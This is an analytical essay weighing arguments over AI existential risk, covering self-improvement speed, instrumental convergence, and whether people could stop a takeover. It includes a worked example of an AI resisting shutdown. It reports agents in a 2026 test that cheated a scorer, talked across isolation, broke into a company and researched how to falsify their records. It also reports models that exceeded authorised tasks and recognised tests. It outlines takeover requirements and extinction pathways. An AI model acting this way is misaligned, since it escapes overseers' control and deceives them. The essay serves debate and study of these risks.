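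Aaronson asked Pinker to imagine a program that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours. Pinker answered that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra part multiplies the candidates by ten, for instance, a thousandfold gain in speed only extends the search to theories with three more parts. Aaronson replied that the program would already have Einstein's talent for ignoring bad candidates, in addition to its speed. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer. He argued that particle accelerators and clinical trials produce data at a rate set by the physical world, and Aaronson had already conceded that his fast Einstein would have to wait for results.

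If researchers spend four-fifths of a project thinking and one-fifth waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times as fast makes the whole project only about five times as fast. If they spend half of it waiting, the project becomes less than twice as fast. This is a good reason to doubt that any AI could cure cancer in a week, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could far surpass people. Better judgement about which experiments to run would also save time, and programming, finding security flaws and proving theorems require few slow experiments.

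### How fast AI spreads

Even a very capable AI changes little until people use it. This is the central argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. (Arvind Narayanan is not the Prakash Narayanan who debated Shapira.) They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adoption, when organisations change how they work. Adoption is usually slow. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power. A hospital that wants AI to prescribe drugs will likewise have to test it, satisfy regulators, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

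Noahpinion disputes part of the history, arguing that a technology often spreads quickly through a particular industry once it becomes useful enough to adopt. Research on electrification supports this. Slow change across a whole economy can consist of many fast changes in different places.

Critics reply that an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for hospitals, regulators or customers. METR's findings support them, since the acceleration at Anthropic came largely from models that nobody outside the company could buy. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

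That estimate also gives Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor some support. If people became 12 times as productive while the models improved less than twice as fast, most of the productivity gain did not lead to faster improvement. Employees may have overstated their gains, since METR took the figure from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the office messaging service. They were also describing the newest model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year, which explains part of the gap. But some of it is probably due to the kind of friction Narayanan and Kapoor describe, even in a company with strong reasons to remove it.

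Their essay makes a good case that AI will not put most people out of work in the next two years. It offers much less evidence about when AI will surpass people, because a laboratory could build a superintelligence while most hospitals were still using old technology. They would reply that a system with no foothold in the world has little power over it, but that is an argument about control rather than about when AI will surpass people.

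### Whether language models are the right route

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text, which conveys too little about how the physical world behaves. Pinker made a related point in 2022, noting that GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, roughly 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child learns to talk well in about three years. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that such enormous training sets at best made up for the lack of a world model, an internal picture of what exists and how it behaves.

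Children learn more efficiently than language models, which suggests that the models learn differently from people, but that doesn't mean they can't overtake people. As Pinker observed, an aeroplane can outperform a bird without working like one. LeCun may also be right about language models, but that wouldn't make superintelligence impossible. He proposes a different kind of AI himself, and if language models stall, companies with a great deal of money and computing power will try other methods.

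Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better than his examples. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he calls today's AI "manifestly unreliable" and says that AI companies have grown rich by promising AGI that they have not delivered. Small error rates compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete a 20-step task only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent a step, it will succeed 82 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 98 per cent of the time. A system that looks hopeless at long tasks can therefore become useful after a modest improvement, especially if it learns to check its own work. For the same reason, a model that impresses people in a demonstration may be no good at running a company.

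Unreliability makes AI less likely to surpass people soon, but it doesn't make AI safe. Marcus himself worries that governments are already using AI in war, where a mistake could start or widen a conflict.

### Whether each advance gets harder

Several economists doubt that AI research will keep accelerating even if AI becomes good at it, because each advance may be harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. To use invented numbers again, suppose that each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, but the next generation takes one and a half times as much research to build. If one generation takes 12 months, the next takes 9, then about 7, then 5. On paper, an endless series of generations would fit into four years. If each generation instead takes three times as much research as the one before, the intervals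 grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27, so progress slows down.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. According to Noahpinion, they also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The technology writer Ramez Naam says that continued acceleration would need exponentially more money and computing power. In September he also cited OpenAI's data showing that AI automated only short pieces of the research process.

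The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems in about three years. He argues that in both fields people can check the answers, and persistent researchers can still find plenty of easy discoveries. Since AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and needs no nights or weekends off, he calculates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week. Progress would probably speed up by less than that, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, and the supply of chips would not automatically keep up with the number of ideas.

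METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop AI progress from accelerating further in the next year. This counts against the economists in the short run, though Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Diminishing returns could still appear later, but if they appear only after AI has overtaken every human expert, people will be dealing with a superintelligence that improves slowly. Noahpinion, who is unsure whether there will be an intelligence explosion, expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within fairly few years at the present steady rate of progress.

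### Whose predictions have held up

Sceptics have repeatedly underestimated what the next model would do. Asked in 2022 whether larger models would avoid the blunders of GPT-3, Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", but the larger models did avoid them. He had added that success on such questions would not show that AI was approaching general intelligence, so this did not refute his main position. Alexander records that in 2023 Pinker observed that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. IT之家 reports that he later admitted he had underestimated language models. In September 2026 Naam said there was no sign yet of acceleration. METR reported a sign of it less than two months later, although Naam would be nearly right if the low end of METR's range is correct.

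Other sceptical claims still stand. AI does not yet do the most important parts of AI research on its own, and Marcus's complaint about reliability remains fair. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Critics say this prediction is already failing, citing an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about the people it debated, was more persuasive than human opponents most of the time. But persuading someone in a debate is much easier than persuading them to act against their own interests. In forecasting, the best people were still ahead in 2026, when critics made that case, though the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would catch up by mid-2027.

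People who expected superintelligence have often named dates that were too early. I. J. Good, who first described machines designing better machines, thought in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than any person would probably exist before 2000. The novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that runaway self-improvement would begin between 2005 and 2030, so his forecast could still come true. The record of *AI 2027* is mixed. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for the transformation, and in late 2026 the world does not look a year away from it. But Pinker, who criticizes them for the date, also reports that their medians were "somewhat longer". A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened, so they thought the transformation less likely than not by the end of 2027. Zvi puts METR's finding on how much AI is speeding up AI research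 several months ahead of their scenario.

These forecasts are too few to establish a rule, but these sceptics' errors were mostly about how well AI would do on tests, while people who expected superintelligence erred mostly about when the world would be transformed. A forecaster who learned from both would expect the next model to be better than the sceptics think, and would distrust any prediction that names a year for that transformation.

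### "Not soon" and "not ever"

Some people inside the industry think AI will far surpass people very soon. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "Superintelligence is arriving", and OpenAI aims to have an AI that can do AI research by March 2028. Companies have reasons to announce ambitious targets, so these statements are better evidence of what the companies are trying to do than of what will happen.

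Of the objections above, only Pinker's claim that there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals could support "not ever". If it were right, preparing for superintelligence would always be pointless, though governments would still have to deal with people who misuse less capable systems. The other objections are about speed or method and support at most "not soon".

The prospect that superintelligence is a long way off is a much weaker reason to do nothing. Suppose it is 20 years away and learning how to control it takes 15 years. Work has to begin within five years, and anyone who waits for clear signs of danger may start too late. There can also be a considerable risk well before the date someone thinks most likely. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2046 might still give it a 10 per cent chance by 2030, and people prepare for events less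 likely than that.

An early date does not automatically favour slowing down either. Noahpinion argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, halving the pace of progress would only delay it from, for example, 2028 to 2030, and that research on making AI safe could not keep up once it began. This is a serious objection to treating a slowdown as a complete solution. But two extra years might let researchers finish a safety method that they could use during the explosion, even if they could not have invented it then.

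Because nobody knows the date, some preparations depend on events instead. Anthropic has committed itself to a threshold that it reaches when its AI makes progress twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI was contributing much. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all AI development inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. In the document it filed in November before selling shares to the public, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra believes Anthropic already has. Outsiders can't settle whether she is right, because Anthropic supplied the data and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

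## Whether such AI would act against people

An AI could far surpass people and still do only what they wanted, so the argument for serious risk also needs its second premise, that such an AI may pursue aims nobody intended. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines a system as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish is a small example, because it keeps playing to win and switches to another plan when its opponent blocks one.

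### High ability with almost any aim

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a highly intelligent machine need not be wise or kind, though many people assume it would be. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. A system could have a great deal of that skill and use it only to count grains of sand or calculate digits of pi.

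Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could understand ethics better than we do, see that counting sand is pointless, and still do it. He draws on the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. A smoker may know what cigarettes do to his lungs and keep smoking because he cares more about the next cigarette. Bostrom adds that his thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Moral truths might exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, but a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever that understanding requires.

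According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have bad aims or could care deeply about people. The thesis doesn't establish how likely either outcome is. Because intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good aims, a system's aims depend on how people build and train it.

### Why different aims lead to similar behaviour

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent systems are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. In "Instrumental Convergence," part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such systems to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

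Suppose the AI in the paper-clip story runs a factory that makes 1 million paper clips a year, and it always picks the option that gives the most paper clips, on average, over the next ten years. Its owners plan to switch it off after one year. If it accepts this, it makes 1 million clips. If it tries to prevent the shutdown and succeeds, it makes 10 million. If it tries and fails, the owners switch it off at once and it makes none. With a 50 per cent chance of success, trying gives an average of 5 million clips, so the AI tries to prevent the shutdown.

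Taking over a second factory of the same size would double the total to 20 million. Reprogramming the AI to make staples would end clip production just as a shutdown would, so the AI would have the same reason to prevent it. This would also be true if the AI's goal were to plant trees or raise money for a children's hospital. In each case, it would try to stay switched on to increase its total, without needing to fear death.

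The example also shows why good behaviour under supervision can be weak evidence. If the chance of success is below 10 per cent, resisting gives fewer than 1 million clips on average, so the AI lets its owners switch it off. They could not tell it from an AI with no reason to resist. MIRI similarly argues that you can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching.

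But the AI in the example resists only because of its aim. An AI that had to make 1 million clips this year, and for which nothing later counted, would gain nothing by resisting. The example also assumes that the AI scores every option with a single number and always chooses the one that scores best. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) calls the general argument the Problem of Power-Seeking and also presents it as holding only under certain assumptions.

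### How training could produce unwanted aims

No company intends to build a machine that turns the world into paper clips, so anyone who argues that such AI would act against people has to explain how companies with ordinary intentions could end up with an AI that has unwanted aims.

MIRI's explanation starts from the fact that engineers don't write a modern AI's aims into it. They choose a learning algorithm and the data, and the algorithm adjusts a huge number of values inside the model until its outputs score well. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more frequent. This works when the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. But if a rater has five minutes to judge a model's summary of a 300-page contract, a fluent summary that leaves out an important clause may score as well as an accurate one, or better if it is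 more pleasant to read. Training then rewards work that looks good, even when it isn't. MIRI expects this to get worse as AI takes on problems that no person can fully check.

Even if raters marked every answer correctly, a model could still learn the wrong aims, because different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. A model that reports its mistakes because it aims to be honest will get the same scores as one that reports them because raters approve, but the two may behave differently once nobody is rating them. MIRI therefore separates outer alignment (choosing the right goal) from inner alignment (getting that goal into the system), and considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. Its main analogy is evolution, which "trained" our ancestors to leave descendants. They developed a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once went with good nutrition. People kept that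 taste after they learned to make junk food, which satisfies it without providing much nutrition.

MIRI argues that companies want AI that can finish long, difficult tasks, which requires persistence in the face of obstacles. If the AI's aims are slightly wrong, people who try to correct it become obstacles too. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

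Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a series of gaps between what executives think they are ordering, what training rewards, what preferences the AI develops, and how it acts on them once it has more power. They conclude that its preferences are vanishingly unlikely to match ours, however people train it. In the supplement, they say the danger is indifference rather than malice. An AI might have thousands of strange preferences, none of them best satisfied by keeping people alive and free. It would also have a reason to stop people from building a rival AI.

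That conclusion is much stronger than the claim that training can go wrong. Examples of failed training support the weaker claim, but "however people train it" also covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Whether the story assumes a will to dominate

Pinker finds the paper-clip story preposterous, mainly because he thinks the people who tell such stories confuse intelligence with motivation. He argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence and the desire for power go together in people because we evolved by competing with each other, and that an engineer who designs an intelligent machine doesn't need to add that desire.

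Bostrom would accept nearly all of this. Pinker's separation of intelligence from motivation is very close to the orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom's paper opens with a warning against reading human drives into machines. He and Pinker disagree about what follows. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) grants that there is no reason to expect AI to lust for power, but points out that more resources make nearly all goals easier to reach. It adds that an AI would not automatically acquire fairness or compassion either. Bostrom compares intermediate goals such as gaining resources to filing a tax return, which many people do every year without any urge to. The AI in the factory example likewise resists shutdown without any ambition to rule.

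In the same book Pinker also found it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to outwit humanity and too stupid to see what its owners meant by "make paper clips". The usual reply is that understanding an intention is different from adopting it. The factory AI could know that its owners wanted a sensible number of clips and still make as many as possible, if its goal was to maximize output. Still, Pinker has a point about the systems companies are building. They train language models to work out what people mean and act on it, and the models usually do. The paper-clip story is useful for showing why an AI's aims matter, but a language model would probably go wrong in some other way.

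### From "goal-directed" to "dangerous"

Katja Grace, a researcher who takes the risk seriously, looked for gaps in the standard argument for it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She acknowledges that many of these gaps may have answers, but three bear directly on whether AI would act against people.

Grace begins with the phrase "goal-directed", which covers very different machines. The factory AI is a utility maximiser, so it always does whatever scores highest on one measure. A thermostat also has a goal, but it only switches the heating on and off. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy for years without looking for new ways to do so. She also doubts that customers want maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company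 in unexpected ways, and if the argument is right about how dangerous maximisers are, buyers have even more reason to avoid them.

MIRI answers that rules don't cover every situation. Over a long project in a changing world, plans keep failing, and a system that gives up or waits for instructions is much less valuable than one that finds another way. This is a persuasive argument that AI will be persistent, since AI companies now sell agents for such work. It is less persuasive as an argument that AI will maximise, because a persistent agent can still respect limits, just as a good builder can overcome many obstacles to finish a house without stealing bricks.

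Grace also questions whether slightly wrong aims would be disastrous. People's values differ, and few of us think the future is worthless if someone else's values shape it. So an AI's values only have to fall within an acceptable range. Yudkowsky has argued that values are fragile, because leaving out just one, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that people leave things out when they write a list from memory, but AI that learns from examples makes different mistakes. Image generators trained on photographs, for example, almost never produce a face without a nose.

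Her comparison is a good reason to doubt that every small error is fatal. But anyone can check a face at a glance, while we can judge a system's values only by what it does, including in situations that training never covered. Grace herself makes an exception for a system that understood it was in training, because it could pretend to have the right aims while its real ones might be anything.

Her third point is that only a system with very distant goals has a reason to reshape the world. Someone trying to win a timed chess game, for example, has no reason to spend the afternoon investing in chess research. Most business goals extend over years at most, so companies may have little reason to train AI to pursue longer ones. A takeover would then be much less likely, but AI could still do harm within the time a task allows. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had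 tasks lasting only days.

### Whether the argument is testable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares tell parables instead of presenting evidence. They say the main chapter on misalignment in Yudkowsky and Soares's book has an 800-word dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and practically no research on real models. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, and they acknowledge that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

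A theory is unfalsifiable if no observation could count against it. Millions of people use AI every day, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendliness tells us little, because its makers repeatedly trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. He might, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

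The comparison to a colleague handing out cookies leaves out why we trust the colleague. We have long experience of people, and very few of them poison their coworkers. We have no experience of superintelligence. An AI is also trained, thousands of times, to behave well whatever its motives are, so its good behavior is weaker evidence of good motives than the colleague's is.

Barnett and colleagues also say the theory predicts nothing testable about present AI, yet they count present AI's good behaviour as evidence against it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because the theory must be testable if that behaviour counts against it. Their complaint is stronger as a criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. The book's online appendix lists misbehaviour by real models, such as regular cheating on coding tasks, as just what the theory predicts, while the authors discount good behaviour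 as a product of training.

Some of that imbalance is justified. The factory AI cooperates whenever it expects to lose, so its cooperation is consistent with both good and bad aims, while trying to block its shutdown would be consistent only with bad ones. But this reasoning applies only to a system that can recognise it would lose and hide its aims. Good behaviour from models too simple to do that is evidence about those models, and weaker evidence about their successors.

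The essay's strongest argument is about evolution. Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection could act only on genes, which contain none of what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas AI training adjusts the network itself. They think AI training is more like upbringing. A child raised where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too. Their argument seriously weakens the analogy with junk food. But upbringing is only partly reassuring, because it also produces people who behave well only in front of their parents, and a child starts out with human instincts that a neural network lacks.

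They add that the misbehaviour on the list looks human, since people also cheat, flatter and hate. That counts against the claim that AI would have bizarre preferences. But as one reader of the essay observed, an AI with ordinary human selfishness and far more than human ability would still be dangerous.

### Whether "misalignment" means anything

Breakthrough Journal criticizes the concept of misalignment. It objects that people call an AI misaligned both when it follows instructions, such as by helping to make a biological weapon, and when it disobeys them, such as by hacking a website to find an answer. It also argues that the term makes sense only if humans share a single will, which they don't. For example, most people would agree that AI should not kill, yet armies are building autonomous weapons that would.

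People do use the word "aligned" loosely. The weapon example is better described as misuse, because the harmful aim came from a person. An AI's makers and users may also want different things, so anyone who calls a system aligned should say with whom. But disagreement between people doesn't make every case unclear. A military drone that destroys the target its commander chose is doing what he intended, even if the rest of the world is appalled. The premise is about systems that do what nobody intended, such as a drone that attacks its own base. Recognizing such a case requires no agreement on what is good for humanity.

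### One incident, two readings

The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI test of their hacking skills, and many of them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 went on to take part in the break-in.

Two METR employees and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents' instructions clearly limited them to one approved way of solving each problem, and agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They also researched how to falsify the records of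 their own work, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check those records for cheating. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

These conclusions have major limitations. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them, and they worried that its account was too charitable. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded from the investigation how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

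Breakthrough Journal interprets the incident as an engineering failure. It says earlier training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the models learned to cheat and cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible problems, vast computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. Much of this agrees with METR, which reports that perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the problems were impossible to solve in the approved way and that OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters against hacking. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available with those filters on.

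On this reading, the agents need not have had any deep aim of their own. They had learned that passing tests was rewarded, so they tried to pass. Some of their behavior doesn't suggest a drive to survive. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and when Hugging Face shut the agents out, some of those still running waited. The investigators also found an agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

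The same facts can also be read in a more worrying way. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve problems honestly, but they pursued a high score instead, and sought unauthorized access and information from a real company that had no part in the test. That looks like small-scale instrumental convergence, because the break-in was useful to them only as a means to a higher score. The agents that risked their own tasks fit the theory too. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that if software can copy itself, the survival of any one copy might matter little as long as something continues to pursue the goal. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

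The two readings conflict less than they seem to. If training rewarded cheating that nobody noticed, then it rewarded behaviour that only looked right, which is the failure MIRI describes. Calling the cause a training error explains the unintended aim without making it any less unintended. Sceptics are right, however, that a wish to pass a test is very far from a wish to replace humanity, and that the conditions were unusually bad. The remaining dispute is whether developers can train such behaviour out as they find it, or whether each fix will leave something similar that appears in the next new situation. (Whether the escape shows that people can't control AI is a separate matter, which depends on how well they could have contained it.)

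### What developers have found since

Some evidence suggests that training can reduce bad behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about principles, including a ban on covert actions, before acting. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, fell about 30-fold. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training has no predictable effect on what a model does. Some covert actions remained, however, and OpenAI conceded that its efforts were "not perfect". If a model acted covertly in 3 per cent of tasks, a 30-fold cut would still leave 1,000 cases per million tasks.

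OpenAI reported further progress in September. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the new model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised tasks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better on average but worse in one kind of situation. A LessWrong reviewer objected in *GPT-6 Astra* that simulations of everyday tasks can't establish that a model is aligned. Transformer adds that the model is remarkably good at recognising tests, so, as in the factory problem, it may behave well because it is being tested.

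On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Mint adds that it sometimes used external tools when doing so was unsafe. An incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training reached the internet, involved a different model.

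OpenAI had also made GPT-6.1 Astra less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. MIRI had predicted something like this, arguing that the persistence that makes an AI useful also makes it dangerous. But OpenAI's decision not to sell the model also fits Grace's argument, because an agent that ignores its limits is a worse product. Her argument would be weaker if a competitor released a similar model and customers bought it anyway.

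The case also complicates the claim by Barnett and colleagues that successive versions become easier to control. That was largely true from GPT-1 to GPT-5, but this version was more capable and less obedient. OpenAI noticed this before releasing it, which is how improvement by trial and error should work, and has said it will look for the cause.

### What would count against each reading

The investigation that METR could not carry out in July would be a good test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks such an inquiry should settle, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would reliably address the cause. Suppose investigators traced the cheating to a faulty reward, OpenAI corrected it, and the cheating disappeared even in situations unlike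 those used in the correction. That would be substantial evidence against the worried reading, especially if the model could not tell that anyone was testing it. The evidence would be stronger still if the same held for several generations of more capable models working on long tasks, without new repairs for each generation.

MIRI would answer that no test for misbehaviour covers an AI that could defeat people, because nobody can safely give such an AI the chance. That justifies keeping some doubt after good results, but not ignoring them, since a theory that predicts misbehaviour in weaker models becomes less credible when careful tests repeatedly find none.

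The sceptical reading would be weaker if developers corrected the rewards and the cheating came back in another form, or if models learned to hide it from the tests that had caught it. It would also be weaker if agents gathered money, access or computing power that their tasks didn't require, or interfered with attempts to retrain them. The clearest evidence against it would be a publicly released model breaking into another company's systems even though its normal safeguards were on and it could have completed its task honestly, because neither weak containment nor an impossible test could explain the break-in.

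## Whether people could stop it

According to the third premise, people might not notice an AI's unwanted aims in time to switch it off, and might no longer have the means to do so. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the usual reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. A superintelligence would be far better than people at planning, persuading and finding weaknesses in complicated systems, so it would foresee their attempts to control it and prepare for them. Once it began to act against people, regaining control would be virtually impossible.

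### What a takeover would require

To take over, an AI would need decisive power, meaning enough that everyone else acting together could not overrule it. Intelligence alone doesn't provide that. The AI would also need resources, including money, chips and electricity, and machines or people to do physical work such as mending power lines and guarding buildings. It would have to prepare in secret, since people could still cut off its electricity, and then either succeed before people reacted or survive their reaction.

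These needs conflict, because an AI that gathers resources slowly gives people more time to notice, while one that acts quickly has fewer resources to fight with. But people might give AI many of those resources, for instance by letting it run factories because it runs them more cheaply.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points to a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to threatening humanity. Defenders of the premise often answer that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. But chess players start with equal pieces. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks will often lose to a decent club player, and people would start a conflict with AI holding nearly all the power stations, factories and armies. So the dispute is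 partly about how much more intelligent than people an AI would have to be to overcome such a handicap.

People could also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would cause this. If faulty AI agents wrecked payment systems and power grids across a continent, governments might be unable to govern. Disruption like this would take much less than decisive power. It would also be easier to recover from, because no AI would be trying to stop people from rebuilding.

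*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that present systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control but are improving in the relevant areas. Its definition of loss of control, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), also covers cases in which people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

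More than 100 experts, who disagree strongly among themselves, guided the Safety Report. Sayash Kapoor helped to write it, and Hinton and Arvind Narayanan advised on it. But it came out in February 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the release of several more capable models. Bengio and colleagues also warned that safety testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The report's finding is good evidence about the systems of early 2026, but it will need to be checked again for each new generation.

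### Whether an AI could kill everyone

RAND's 2025 study examined the most extreme outcome, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would try.

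They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to wipe out humanity. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland.

The team judged disease a plausible threat. A single pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too.

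Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, even if an AI sped it up, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The world makes more plastic than that each year, but an AI would have to get the gases made without international monitors noticing.

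To carry out any of these plans, Vermeer writes, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, but the team thought it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

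Both sides can therefore quote the study. It began with the hypothesis that no such scenario exists and ended with two that the team could not dismiss, though it found that each would be immensely hard to carry out. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) presents the study as reassurance that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain disaster. He would rather reduce the number of warheads, restrict the dangerous gases, watch for pandemics and fund AI safety research, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone.

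The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND examined only three methods, and that a system much cleverer than the researchers might find a fourth. One reader replied that critics who say this should describe at least one such method. That is a fair request, but failing to think of a method is only weak evidence that none exists.

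The group also argues that RAND's standard is too strict, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or roughly one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

This is a good argument that control is easier to achieve than extinction. But it makes control look easier than it was, because the Dutch also surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could carry out further threats. An AI would still need soldiers, robots or willing helpers to do the same. The Netherlands was freed five years later because other countries had kept fighting, whereas after a worldwide takeover there would be nobody outside to help.

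### Whether ability brings power

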